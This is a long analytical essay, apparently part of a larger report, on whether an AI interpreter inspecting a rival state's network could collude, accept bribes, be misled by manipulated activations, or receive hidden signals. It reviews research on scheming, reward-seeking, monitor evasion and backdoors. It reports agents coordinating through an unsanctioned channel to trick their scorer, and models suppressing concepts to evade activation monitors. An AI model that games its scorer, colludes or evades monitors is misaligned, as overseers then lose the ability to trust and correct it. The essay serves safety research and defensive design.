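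State A's engineers could also introduce a preference themselves. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a classifier trained in the standard way has no preference between its categories, but one that artificially gives double weight to one category does. To reduce false alarms, State A might similarly penalise a mistaken "yes" twice as heavily as a mistaken "no". It would be safer to train the interpreter to report an honest probability and then set the alarm threshold in separate code, where everyone can see it.

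LawZero's early systems may not meet the assumptions either. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that in the first versions "probably the math doesn't apply", though he expects them to improve on existing monitors. LawZero plans to start with smaller models and fine-tuning, which could show whether the method makes models more honest. Bengio and colleagues agree that experiments on pre-trained models could provide such evidence, but the theorem would not cover those models.

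### Is the predictor really not an agent?

The main criticism of Scientist AI is that it draws too sharp a line between predictors and agents. In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic argued that a system trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once someone uses its classifications to choose moves. The critic added that a system which predicts agents over long periods will learn how agents achieve their goals, and that a model of deceptive agents might come to apply what it knows about deception to itself. The essay *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* prompted an older version of this worry, that the best predictor may be a consequentialist (a system that chooses its outputs for their effects) because consequentialist reasoning works on so many kinds of problem.

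A defender of the proposal replied that the difference lies in how a system selects its outputs. An agent pursuing a certain outcome will change its answer if people change how they respond to it, but a predictor won't, because its answer depends on what is true. Suppose State A raises its threshold for blocking a network from 10 percent to 50 percent. An honest interpreter that had reported a 30 percent risk will report 30 percent again. One whose goal is to get the network blocked might raise its report to 55 percent. State A could use this as a test, but an interpreter whose goal is to keep the network from being blocked could report 5 percent both times and look consistent.

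Bengio and colleagues argue that even if goals arise inside the Predictor by accident, it could cause serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of false "safe" judgements, and that such patterns are rare. They add that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. The dispute is therefore largely about the size of C_bad. If pursuing goals helps a network predict well, training could favour goal-directed predictors even though nobody rewards them for influencing events. Bengio and colleagues expect any such effect to be small, but they have not measured it.

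*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) separately objects that a Scientist AI acting as a filter cannot be relied on to catch everything harmful, and that if it is trustworthy and as capable as the untrusted system, people have little reason to run that system at all. The second point has less force for State A, because State B decides to run the untrusted network. The first point applies, and *AI Safety* recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

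Another critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that a system cannot learn what causes what without either acting or making causal assumptions. Interpreters face a version of this problem, since recordings of a network's activations may not show which ones drive its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues reply that the surrounding code or people can gather new information and pass it to the Predictor as evidence. With State B's permission, State A's engineers could suppress part of the network's activity, see how its behaviour changes and give the interpreter the results.

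## How short-sighted systems can still cooperate or be bribed

Suppose State A cannot get a predictor like LawZero's and instead uses an interpreter whose only goal is the highest possible score on its current report. This interpreter could still collude, because some benefits of cooperation arrive immediately, and a briber may be able to make a later benefit count towards the current score. The argument that short-sightedness prevents collusion applies only when a false report lowers the current score by c points and any benefit comes later.

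### Cooperation between agents that never communicate

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a series of agents that each get one turn with a button. Pressing it gives the agent 1 point and takes 10 points from the next agent. Each agent cares only about its own turn, so it seems every agent should press the button.

However, the agents all reason in the same way, and they know it. If an agent presses, it can infer that the agent before it pressed too, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, it can infer that the previous agent also refrained, so it expects 0. The agent therefore expects 9 more points on its own turn from refraining, which undermines premise 1. This kind of cooperation, called superrational, needs no messages or promises, and Hubinger's honest imitator has to exclude it.

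The agents do not have to be identical to cooperate. If q is the probability that the predecessor made the same choice, pressing is worth 1 − 10q and refraining is worth −10(1 − q), so refraining is better when q is above 0.55. The first agent has no predecessor and gains nothing by refraining, but *Non-myopia stories* points out that it may still refrain if it thinks a predecessor might exist. When the agents are exactly alike, refraining is better if the probability that a predecessor exists is above 10 percent.

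Successive copies of State A's interpreter could face a similar choice. Suppose that whenever a copy reports a hidden aim, State A makes the next round of tests much harder. A copy that reports honestly then gains a point, but the next copy loses several. State A can prevent ordinary bargaining by wiping the interpreter's memory after each inspection, but the copies will still be just as alike.

Whether they would cooperate depends on how they make decisions. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what its action will cause. It can't change what its predecessor chose, so it presses. Under functional decision theory, an agent asks what would follow if every agent with the same reasoning chose as it does, so it refrains. An interpreter with no interest in the future could follow either theory, so State A needs to know how it makes decisions as well as its discount factor.

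### Uncertainty about one's place or role

In another version of the game, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after turn 1,000. An agent that knows it is on turn 5 will press. An agent that doesn't know its turn and assigns probability s to being past turn 1,000 expects 1 − 10s points from pressing, so it refrains when s is above 10 percent. It is protecting itself in case it is one of the agents that lose points, and needs no theory about similar agents to do this.

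State A deliberately creates this kind of uncertainty when it hides test networks among real ones, and this usually helps it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes systems that would go further and act as if they were in training even when given strong evidence that they were not. Training may favour them slightly, since a system that makes less effort whenever it believes it isn't being scored will sometimes be wrong. The uncertainty harms State A only if a false report would earn enough points in real inspections. With the earlier figure of one test in 100, a gain of just over 0.01 points in each real inspection would make lying worthwhile.

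*Open Problems with Myopia* also describes two short-sighted players, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives Alice's payoffs, first in the ordinary game and then in a version with a 50 percent chance that the players' actions are swapped, in which case each gets the payoff the other would have had.

| Alice's choice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob cooperates, possible swap | Bob defects, possible swap |
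|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

In the ordinary game, defection is only weakly dominant. Alice gets more by defecting if Bob cooperates, but if Bob defects she gets −1 either way. With the possible swap, she does better by cooperating whatever Bob does, because if she defects she may be defecting against herself. Cooperation is strictly better once the chance of a swap exceeds one third, and the threshold is the same in a standard dilemma where mutual defection gives each player 0. *Open Problems with Myopia* compares this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they do not know who they will turn out to be.

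An interpreter derived from State B's base model might conceivably be uncertain whether it was the inspector or the network being inspected. But a one-in-three doubt seems unlikely when it has just received a set of activations and a question about them.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a stranger case, which it calls counterfactual mugging, where an agent chooses between two buttons. STOP ends the series and earns the agent 1 point. DEFERENCE takes 1 point from the agent and gives its predecessor 10. An agent that already exists seems to do best by pressing STOP. But if its predecessor predicted its choice before allowing it to exist, only agents that defer ever get a turn. State A would set up something similar if it let each version of its interpreter approve the next. A new version might then give the reports its predecessor selected for, on the theory that it would not otherwise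 be in use. State A can avoid this by having people approve each version or by basing approval on unrelated tests.

### Decision theories that exclude cooperation

*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent using it would defect against its own copies, cheat on any deal with agents it cannot communicate with, never doubt who or where it is, and refuse counterfactual muggings. It would also never turn itself into a different kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory (CDT) meets most of these requirements but not the last, because a CDT agent can sometimes foresee that it would score higher if it reasoned differently, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

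One commenter on the essay objected that the rule against self-doubt does not achieve its purpose, because an agent can be quite certain that it is in a simulation. Developers would have to make it believe specifically that it is in the original world, and the commenter doubted that anyone could shape an AI system's beliefs so precisely. The commenter expected building such an agent to be about as hard as building one with good values.

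*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* develops a more exact proposal. An LCDT ("lonely CDT") agent decides using a causal model of the world, but first cuts the last link in every path from its own choice to another agent's choice. Its own later choices count as another agent's. It can still predict how others will behave, but it assumes that nothing it does now will change their decisions.

One of the test problems is a simple model of scheming. An agent goes through training steps, which an overseer watches, and then deployment steps, which nobody watches. The agent can't tell the two apart. If it defects in training, it gets 1 point and the run ends. If it defects in deployment, it gets 4 points. If it cooperates, it gets nothing and moves to the next step. The designers want a badly motivated agent to defect immediately so that they can catch it. With one step of each kind, the best fixed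 policy is to defect with probability 5/8, which scores about 1.56 points on average, compared with 1 for always defecting. An agent with that policy gets past the overseer three times in eight. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't influence the overseer, so only the 4 points in deployment affect its choice, and it defects at the first step.

In another problem, closer to an interpreter's work, an agent must predict a person's choices over several rounds. If it gets every early round wrong, the person becomes easy to predict in the last round, which is worth the most. A CDT agent therefore makes the early mistakes on purpose, while an LCDT agent predicts honestly throughout because it does not believe its predictions affect the person.

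The proposal has several gaps, and they matter for State A:

- If a human grader scores the reports, an LCDT interpreter believes that its answer cannot change the grader's decision. It is then indifferent between a true report and a false one. State A would have to score its tests with a fixed program that compares each report with the known answer.
- The agent's model of the world must mark the other agents correctly. An interpreter's job is to read a network as a mechanism made of weights and activations, so it could easily fail to mark State B's network as an agent, and the protection would disappear.
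- Long-term plans remain possible if they do not depend on influencing an agent. For example, an LCDT agent could start building a factory if it expected its later self to carry on with the work. This is a small risk in an interpreter whose only output is a report.

There is also no established way to train a neural network to follow LCDT or to confirm that it does. LCDT is mainly useful to State A because it precisely describes what a short-sighted interpreter would have to ignore.

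### How selection can bring the future back

The danger so far has come from interpreters that cooperate despite being short-sighted. State A's own development process could also make an interpreter less short-sighted, contrary to premise 2.

*Non-myopia stories* describes 100 AI systems that collect stamps. Each day, every system gets a reward for the stamps it collected that day, and every 10 days gradient descent adjusts its weights. Every 50 days, the developers copy the weights of the best 50 systems over those of the worst 50. A system that spends today preparing to collect many more stamps tomorrow loses some of today's reward, but it does well in the 50-day comparison. The copying therefore favours systems that plan ahead, even though the daily rewards favour short-sighted ones. When Krueger and colleagues added a similar copying step to the training of simple learners in 2020, far-sighted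 behaviour sometimes appeared, both in reinforcement learning and in systems trained only to predict.

Developers ordinarily apply a weaker form of this selection when they try different training settings and keep whatever works best. It is unclear whether they select strongly enough to matter. If State A trains eight interpreters and keeps one, it can end up with a far-sighted interpreter only if one of the eight was already far-sighted. The risk grows if State A repeats the process many times and judges the candidates by their cumulative results over a series of inspections.

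Even without an outer loop, graders can lead an interpreter to consider long-term effects. Suppose State A can't check a report, so its graders score the report by how well they expect things to go if State A acts on it. The interpreter can then raise its score by estimating the consequences of each possible report and choosing one that leads to consequences the graders like. An interpreter that does this has learned to select reports for their long-term effects, even though each inspection still ends with a single immediate score.

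*Non-myopia stories* also retells Hubinger's argument that training might create long-term goals directly. Suppose an interpreter has acquired a preference for answering "no". If it cares only about the present, it answers "no" on State A's tests even when that is wrong, and loses points. If it also cares about the future, it may answer the tests correctly so that training doesn't remove the preference. Gradient descent could therefore improve the interpreter's score by making it far-sighted, if that takes a smaller change than removing the preference. This is speculative, but it means that a rising test score could be a sign of far-sightedness.

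### Bribes

Even an interpreter that would never cooperate for free might accept payment. Suppose State B, or its network, promises a later reward R for a clean report. Let p be how much more likely the interpreter thinks it is to receive R if it lies than if it tells the truth. Lying then pays if

pR > c

The discount from the earlier argument doesn't apply if the interpreter doesn't care when its reward arrives, and it may not. Suppose it wants a high score on this report, and State B's network offers to seize State A's records in ten years and change the score from 0 to 1. If the network does this, the interpreter gets what it wanted. An interpreter that cared about nothing after the inspection would ignore the offer. Both might be called short-sighted, and they would behave alike on any test that gives the reward immediately.

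If c is 0.01 and R is 1, lying is worthwhile for the interpreter when it thinks lying raises its chance of payment by more than 1 percentage point. State A can make half of all inspections tests, which raises c to 0.5 and the threshold to 50 percentage points. But if the interpreter values higher scores without limit, a promise of 1,000 score points lowers the threshold to 0.05 percentage points.

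State A's interpreter might not seek reward in this way, but some AI systems do seek it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In one set, the program that grades the model rewards a certain coding style, while another authority, such as the developer's leadership, wants the opposite. The other set reverses the two. If the copies then write different code, the difference shows which authority the model follows. In versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved before any safety training, the grader's influence grew during reinforcement learning, while that of the other authorities stayed close to zero. A late version's willingness to break a promise to a supervisor also depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded.

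In a separate example from Højmark and colleagues, a model asked for a random odd number answered 4 because stray text in its input implied, without support, that a grader rewarded even numbers. They do not distinguish models that want reward for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another goal, so the results do not show that o3 would wait years for a reward. The results do suggest that State A should prefer a starting model that has had little reinforcement learning.

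The interpreter also has to believe that the briber will keep its promise. In a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker, someone stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a lift once they reach town. The passenger will have nothing to gain by paying once they arrive, so a driver who foresees this leaves without them. State B's network would be in the passenger's position after taking power, and an interpreter that understood this would put p near zero. Redwood Research is not much reassured, because a network that controlled the reward system could keep its promise while giving up almost nothing, and even a slight regard for those who had helped it might be enough to make it do so.

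State A has some ways to lower p or make R less attractive. It could delete the record of each inspection so that nobody can later reward that run, as Redwood Research suggests for monitors. State A would then lose evidence it might need if a clean report later proved false, although it could rerun the interpreter if it kept the activations. An LCDT interpreter would ignore the offer if it recognised the briber as an agent, because it would assume that its report could not influence the briber's decision to reward it.

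Alternatively, State A could give the interpreter most of what it wants in advance. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-motivated system to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer when obedience is the best way to get food, but not when the trainer can't see it or there is spilled food nearby. A well-fed dog is less interested in the spill. Similarly, State A might promise the interpreter a high score for any report that State A has no reason to think false. But a satisfied interpreter may also put less effort into the inspection, unless it has some other reason to do it well.

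### Payments from parties that never make contact

A bribe normally requires a message, which State B would have to get past State A, perhaps by hiding it in the activations. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026) argues that a message may not be necessary. In Redwood Research's later summary, whoever ends up in power will probably use at least a little of what they have to reward AI systems that helped, because doing so would take so few resources. An interpreter can work this out without hearing from anyone. If it expects State B's network to win, it has a reason to answer "no" today. Redwood Research calls this plausible but quite uncertain, and expects the temptation to be greatest for systems that monitor high-stakes situations, since many parties would want to influence them. An interpreter that judges a rival state's network is one of these systems.

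The winner could rewrite old scores or use "anthropic capture", which means running many simulations of the original inspection and immediately rewarding each simulated interpreter that answers "no". An interpreter that can't tell whether it is in a simulation faces the same problem as the agent that doesn't know its turn. If it gives probability s to being simulated, lying pays when

sR > (1 − s)c

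If R is 1 and c is 0.01, s has to be only about 1 percent for the incentive to work. If half of all real inspections are tests, that threshold rises to one third. The incentive affects even an interpreter that cares about nothing after the inspection, because a simulated interpreter would get its reward immediately.

State A might also win and reward honest interpreters afterwards, so the interpreter's incentives depend on whom it expects to be in control and what it thinks they will want. If it considers both outcomes equally likely and expects equal rewards, the two incentives cancel, leaving only the ordinary penalty c to affect its choice. State A can therefore strengthen the incentive to be honest by credibly promising to reward honesty. Redwood Research also considers giving a system false confidence that its developers will stay in control. It expects undesirable side effects in general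 but thinks this might be useful in monitors. This seems unwise for State A, since an interpreter misled about who is likely to seize power may also misjudge the network it is inspecting.

### Whether training removes these tendencies

A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* is more optimistic. Standard reinforcement learning strengthens whatever actions lead to reward for the system that took them. If training includes prisoner's dilemmas, a system that cooperates with its copies earns less than it could have by defecting, so training weakens its tendency to cooperate. The same applies to counterfactual muggings and Parfit's hitchhiker. The commenter therefore expects reward-seeking systems not to collude if developers train them in situations similar enough to the real one. *Non-myopia stories* agrees that short-sighted training works against cooperation that lowers immediate reward.

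State A's engineers could apply this directly by building test networks that offer bribes or hint at future rewards, and penalising the interpreter whenever it gives in. The interpreter would repeatedly lose points without receiving what the network had promised. This should work well against crude offers, and the tests also raise c.

Training would work less well against distant incentives. An interpreter might give honest answers throughout training because it thinks somebody is simulating it and rewarding honesty. It would behave just like an interpreter that never considered this possibility, so training would have nothing to correct. The commenter's main remaining concerns are this and the difficulty of guaranteeing that a system will not change how it makes decisions. Training also loses its influence once it ends, and it can favour cooperation if developers select groups of systems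 by their combined results.

Score-seeking systems can cooperate on a large scale when they have the means. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes coordinated for days through an unsanctioned channel to trick the program that scored them, according to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and Redwood Research (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked (noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*).

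Those agents had tools, time and a way to exchange messages. They also shared an interest in fooling the scorer, since a method that worked would help them all. A narrow interpreter that reads activations, gives one answer and then loses its memory has none of those means. It also earns its score by exposing the inspected model, so their interests conflict. The incident is more relevant to State A's plan to use 20 interpreters. If one program scored them all, they would share an interest in learning its weaknesses, and State A would have to make sure that the channels between them were closed.

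### Predictors that want nothing

Every case in this section depends on the interpreter wanting something, even if only a good score on a single report. A pure predictor wants nothing, so R is worth nothing to it and no value of p gives it a reason to lie. It also gains nothing when its copies show restraint.

A short-sighted interpreter belongs in this category only if it is also "consequence-blind", the term *Non-myopia stories* uses for a system that is indifferent to the effects of its own predictions. Bengio and colleagues aim for this indifference with consequence-invariant training.

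A bribe could still affect a predictor indirectly if State A asked it the wrong question. State A might train its interpreter to predict what an expert inspector would write. If the activations then contained an offer that would tempt such an inspector, the accurate prediction might be a corrupt report. State A should instead ask the interpreter whether the network has a hidden aim.

A predictor asked that question would treat the offer as evidence of scheming. Suppose that 10 percent of networks are scheming, that 20 percent of those offer a bribe, and that only one in 1,000 harmless networks appears to offer one. An interpreter that finds an offer should then raise its estimated probability of scheming from 10 percent to about 96 percent.

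## How an inspected network can mislead an interpreter that has no goals

A predictor without goals can't be bribed, but it can still give a wrong answer if someone else controls its input. For example, an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, has no goals, yet a change to a picture too small for a person to notice can change its answer. Researchers have known about these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, for more than a decade, as Ladner and Althoff note in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

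Small changes can have this effect because there are so many of them. A modest colour picture contains about 150,000 numbers, and changing any one of them moves the classifier's score for "cat" slightly up or down. If a tiny change to each number lowers the score by 0.0001 points, all the changes together lower it by 15 points.

State A's interpreter is in the same position as the classifier, whether or not it has goals, because nearly all of its input, including weights and activations, comes from State B's network.

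Altered weights can mislead even a tool that involves no learning. Feature visualisation is a fixed procedure that generates the picture that most strongly activates one unit of a network, to show what the unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered an image classifier so that the procedure displayed pictures of their choosing. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In a second network, they made the procedure produce nearly the same picture for all 512 units of a layer, with no loss of accuracy. Testing either network's behaviour would therefore have given little or no sign of the alteration.

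They also proved a limit on what such pictures can tell anyone. Let f(x) be a unit's response to an input x. Visualisation finds the inputs that give the highest and lowest responses, f_max and f_min. Someone who ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint between those two responses will be wrong by at most

(f_max − f_min)/2

No way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because there is always another network with the same pictures and different behaviour. A better guarantee is possible only if the reader already knows a great deal about the network, for example that the unit's response is constant. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an auditor who did not train the network cannot rely on feature visualisation. State A is such an auditor. The proof doesn't cover activation oracles, which read a network's responses to many texts,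 but those texts are still a small sample of what the network might encounter.

### When an interpretation can be certified

Many interpretability tools read a stand-in for part of the network instead of the network itself. Researchers train the stand-in to imitate one layer using features that people can label, such as "mould growth" or "copyright". Ladner and Althoff tested whether these features survive a change in wording that keeps the meaning. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the change, using the overlap

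J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the two sets of features, and J is 1 if they are identical. For one type of stand-in for GPT-2, an early language model, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27 after a one-word change and 0.05 after a full rephrasing. An overlap of 0.05 means that about two of the 20 features remained. Across the five model families tested, the average overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 for a one-word change and from 0.13 to 0.54 for a full rephrasing.

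In one example, a request about culturing a laboratory sample lost all of its biological features, so an auditor relying on them might have let the request through. Ladner and Althoff found this worst case by searching among possible activations, and an ordinary synonym would usually have a smaller effect. Some of the instability also comes from the model itself. GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21 percent of the one-word changes, and a faithful readout should change when the model's computation does.

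These experiments show that interpretations are fragile, but they don't prove how bad the problem can get. The proof concerns how far a stand-in can depart from the network it imitates. Let h be the activations at some layer, s(h) the stand-in's reconstruction of them, and H a set that contains every h within a chosen region. The certificate states that

‖h − s(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

where the bars with the infinity sign denote the largest difference in any single number. If δ is small, the stand-in stays close to the network throughout the region, including for inputs that an adversary chose.

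To obtain a certificate, State A would need the weights of both the layer and the stand-in, and would have to fix the region in advance around a particular sentence. The calculation takes about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. For GPT-2, the typical bound in an early layer was below 1, about as much as the model's own activations moved under the same changes in wording. In later layers, the bound became so loose that Ladner and Althoff doubt the interpretations mean much. Attacks also produced larger real errors in those layers, so the looser bounds were not due only to a conservative proof.

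Retraining one stand-in with the certificate in mind reduced its bound by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive every change in the region. Ladner and Althoff cannot yet combine the certificates for separate layers into one for a whole model. An activation oracle is a whole language model, so State A could not currently certify one this way.

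A certificate would also leave two of State A's questions open. It covers only inputs near the tested sentence, so it would not reveal how the network behaves on a very different input, such as one that triggers a backdoor. A stand-in can also be faithful but incomplete, and if none of its features represents the hidden aim, the readout will omit it, however small δ is.

### Who or what could create the misleading structure

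A network has little direct control over its own weights, because training sets them. State B's engineers could plant a backdoor. A structure that misleads the interpreter could also arise by accident, through training that rewards passing the interpreter's inspection, or through deliberate planning by the model.

State A can also weaken its own activation oracle by accident. It might train the oracle on State B's network to make it a specialist, but Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make an oracle worse at finding what that network hides. They trained copies of a model to hold a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and avoid saying it, then trained an oracle on each copy's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model recovered a copy's secret word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent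 for oracles trained on copies with a different secret and 35 percent for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret.

A simple classifier could still find the word inside the oracle, and undoing the training in some of the oracle's middle layers made it more likely to name the word. When a network held both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the other oracle did the reverse. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training but didn't help answer the training questions. A hidden aim in State B's network could be just as constant. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words, and the effect was smaller in copies that refused all questions about the secret. Still, State A has good reason not to train its interpreter on the network it is about to inspect.

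Nobody placed anything in the activations in this experiment, so the result is as much an honest error as manipulation. Tests may miss such errors. Bauer and colleagues warn that activation oracles are hard to evaluate because they can recover the text the network was reading. An oracle that guesses from that text can appear to have read the network's thoughts.

Training that rewards passing the interpreter is more dangerous. Suppose State B penalises its network whenever an interpreter like State A's reports a hidden aim. State B might even add this penalty in good faith, to make sure its network passes. Gradient descent can avoid the penalty by removing the aim, or by changing how the network represents it until the interpreter no longer recognises it. If the second change is easier, training may make it even though neither the network nor the engineers planned it. *Measuring Activation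 Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers had already fine-tuned models to evade monitors that read their activations.

### Whether a model can disguise its own thoughts

To mislead an interpreter deliberately, a model would need to know how its thoughts appear to the interpreter. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives a reason to doubt that it would. Ordinary training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on how it represents its thoughts internally. A model could therefore learn to write innocent text without learning how to make its activations look innocent. Nanda says that if sophisticated aliens read his mind, he likewise would not know how to hide deceptive thoughts from their tools.

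Nanda also describes the opposing view, that a model that expects inspection may not need to disguise its deceptive thoughts if it can avoid having them during the inspection. It could settle on a plan in rare moments and then follow habits that serve the plan, without thinking about why. An interpreter that read its activations while it was following those habits would accurately report that it found no deception.

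Kowalski and colleagues have since shown that models have some of the control this would require. They asked 25 open models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as bread, or while not thinking about it. Most of the models could strengthen the concept in their activations on request, and many could adjust it to a requested level. As far as the researchers know, nobody had trained the models to do this. In two model families whose training the researchers could follow, the ability grew from early in training.

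Monitors easily detected the concept when the models were thinking about it, but mostly missed it when the models were told not to. Simple classifiers with a 1 percent false alarm rate caught only 5 to 21 percent of those cases. A natural-language autoencoder named the concept in 32 percent of cases where the model was thinking about it, and in none of the 500 cases where the model was suppressing it.

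But the monitors may have been right. Most models only returned the concept to the level it had when nobody had mentioned it, so they may have stopped thinking about bread. This is still a problem for State A, because a scheming network could pass in the same way, by not thinking about its aim during the inspection. However, it would have to do this without instructions, and a hidden aim that shapes many decisions is probably harder to stop thinking about than bread. The models' control was also coarse. None could confine a concept to a chosen layer, and several of the newest models were among the worst at the task.

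Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested what happens when a model does get feedback. They scored a model's activations, showed the model its score after every turn, and asked it to raise or lower the score. When the models could choose their own sentences, one moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But it moved other models' scores about as much, so it had probably learned which sentences affected the score and had no special access to its own activations.

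The researchers then kept the sentence the same, so that only a change in how the model processed it could affect the score. Three of the ten models had slight control over their scores, with differences of 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points between trying to raise them and trying to lower them. For the other seven, the difference was within 0.2 points of zero. In a further test, eight models tried to influence monitors for deception and five other concepts. None learned to lower a monitor's score, although one could raise it by about a point. Letting the models reason first did not produce a lasting effect.

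For now, these results favour Nanda's argument, even though the conditions were easier for the models than a real inspection would be. But the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Baldelli and colleagues do not rule out greater control in more capable ones. The first experiment also suggests that State A would do better to inspect the network on fixed texts than on text the network writes. It would also do well to avoid long sessions, because the monitors' scores drifted by tens of points over a conversation whatever the models were trying to do.

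### Whether the interpreter must be as capable as the network

All of this evidence comes from models that are probably weaker than the one State A would inspect. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written about AI risk, argues that a tool for detecting deception has to be about as capable as the network it examines. He imagines a tool T that turns a network M into a short description T(M), which an overseer O then reads to reach a verdict, O(T(M)). If a scheming network M₁ and a harmless network M₂ have the same description, then

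O(T(M₁)) = O(T(M₂))

and the overseer gives both the same verdict, however intelligent it is. The tool is the weakest link because it must leave things out to keep the description short.

Barnett's example is a network that recognises cars and handles day and night differently. The tool's description of the network might leave out the check for darkness as a minor lighting detail. But if the developers will deploy the network only at night, that check could trigger its misbehaviour. A network that could predict which details the tool was likely to drop could hide its trigger among them. A tool that could prevent this could already detect deception by itself, so Barnett suggests training a detector directly on networks, without the description. He concedes that a human overseer cannot be trained in this way.

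Hubinger agrees that there is little hope once a network is fully deceptive and trying to fool the tools. He thinks developers should use the tools to guide training so that such a network never develops. A weak tool may be enough for this if deception develops gradually, because it only has to catch the first, clumsy attempts. Suppose developers inspect a network every thousand training steps, using an earlier version of it that they trust. They only need to be confident that the network can't go from harmless to able to fool that version within a thousand steps. Hubinger adds that a network must stop being short-sighted before it can become deceptive, so developers can look for that change as an earlier sign.

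State A can't use this approach, because State B trained the network and hands it over finished. Hubinger himself says that if someone can hand you any model and ask whether it is deceptive, "you've already lost". State B could provide versions saved earlier in training, and State A could look for when an aim first appeared. But State A would need proof that these versions came from the real training run and that none were missing, because State B could supply a different set if it had something to hide.

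Barnett thinks Hubinger's verdict on finished networks is probably too pessimistic, unless the network is much smarter than its overseer. He expects a detector trained directly to find deception to be very good at it. State A's interpreter is close to the detector he has in mind, but another participant in the discussion questioned where the training examples would come from and why success on them would carry over to real networks. State A has the same problem, since the aims its engineers plant in test networks may not resemble State B's. State A could make the interpreter more capable, but that may make it harder to keep free of goals.

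### Safeguards and their limits

State A's best protection is to prevent State B's network from adapting to the interpreter. State B could first commit to a fixed set of weights, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them. State A would choose its interpreter only after that, so neither State B's training nor the network's own planning could target the choice directly.

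This order of events would not protect State A from general evasion methods. Baldelli and colleagues cite work in which models fine-tuned to hide harmless concepts from some monitors also evaded monitors they had never encountered. State B may also be able to guess the interpreter, particularly if State A has to build it from State B's base model using a published method.

Repeated attempts weaken the safeguard further. Suppose a scheming network has a 5 percent chance of getting a clean report. If State B can submit 20 different versions, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. State A should therefore treat a failed inspection as evidence about every later version and choose a new interpreter for each one.

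Kowalski and colleagues recommend that developers never train models against activation monitors, because this may hide a capability without removing it. State A can keep its interpreter secret and report only "yes" or "no", but State B could still retrain its network until the answer is "no", which would in effect be training against the interpreter. State A also can't check whether State B has already trained the network against its own similar interpreters.

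Using several interpreters helps when they have different weaknesses. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, oracles trained on other networks often found the word that the specialist missed. But different designs are not always enough. Kowalski and colleagues tested four kinds of monitor that work in very different ways, and all of them mostly missed the suppressed concepts. All four were reading the same activations, which contained little or no trace of those concepts.

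Models have only coarse control over their activations, so Kowalski and colleagues suggest instead reading layers or types of word where a model cannot easily adjust them. State A could also run behavioural tests, such as placing the network in situations designed to tempt it into revealing its aim, or questioning many separate copies and comparing their answers. A network that avoided thinking about its aim throughout the interpreter's inspection might still act on it in these tests. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to provide highly reliable safeguards, but he still values it as one source of evidence among several, because its errors should differ from those of behavioural tests.

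## Hidden signals and the effect of shared training

A misleading input can fool an interpreter that understands nothing about it, but a steganographic signal requires a sender and a receiver who share a convention for what an ordinary-looking pattern means. The standard illustration is the prisoners' problem, which *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) credits to a 1984 paper by Simmons. Two prisoners may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter, so they have to hide their escape plan in innocent text that the recipient can decode only by knowing the convention.

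In an inspection, the network is the sender, the interpreter is the receiver and State A is the warden. For collusion to succeed, the interpreter must also respond to the message by answering "no". An interpreter with goals might do so because the message promises it something, but a promise gives an interpreter without goals no reason to comply. In that case, the convention has to include the response, so that the pattern triggers a "no" in the way a backdoor would.

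State A therefore needs to know how its interpreter could have acquired such a convention. Someone might have trained the interpreter to use it, the interpreter and the network might have inherited it from a common ancestor, or both systems might settle on the same obvious code.

### Conventions that come from training

State B could install a convention on purpose if it supplied the interpreter or its base model. Training can also create one that nobody wanted, as happened in the loan-review experiment by Farquhar and colleagues.

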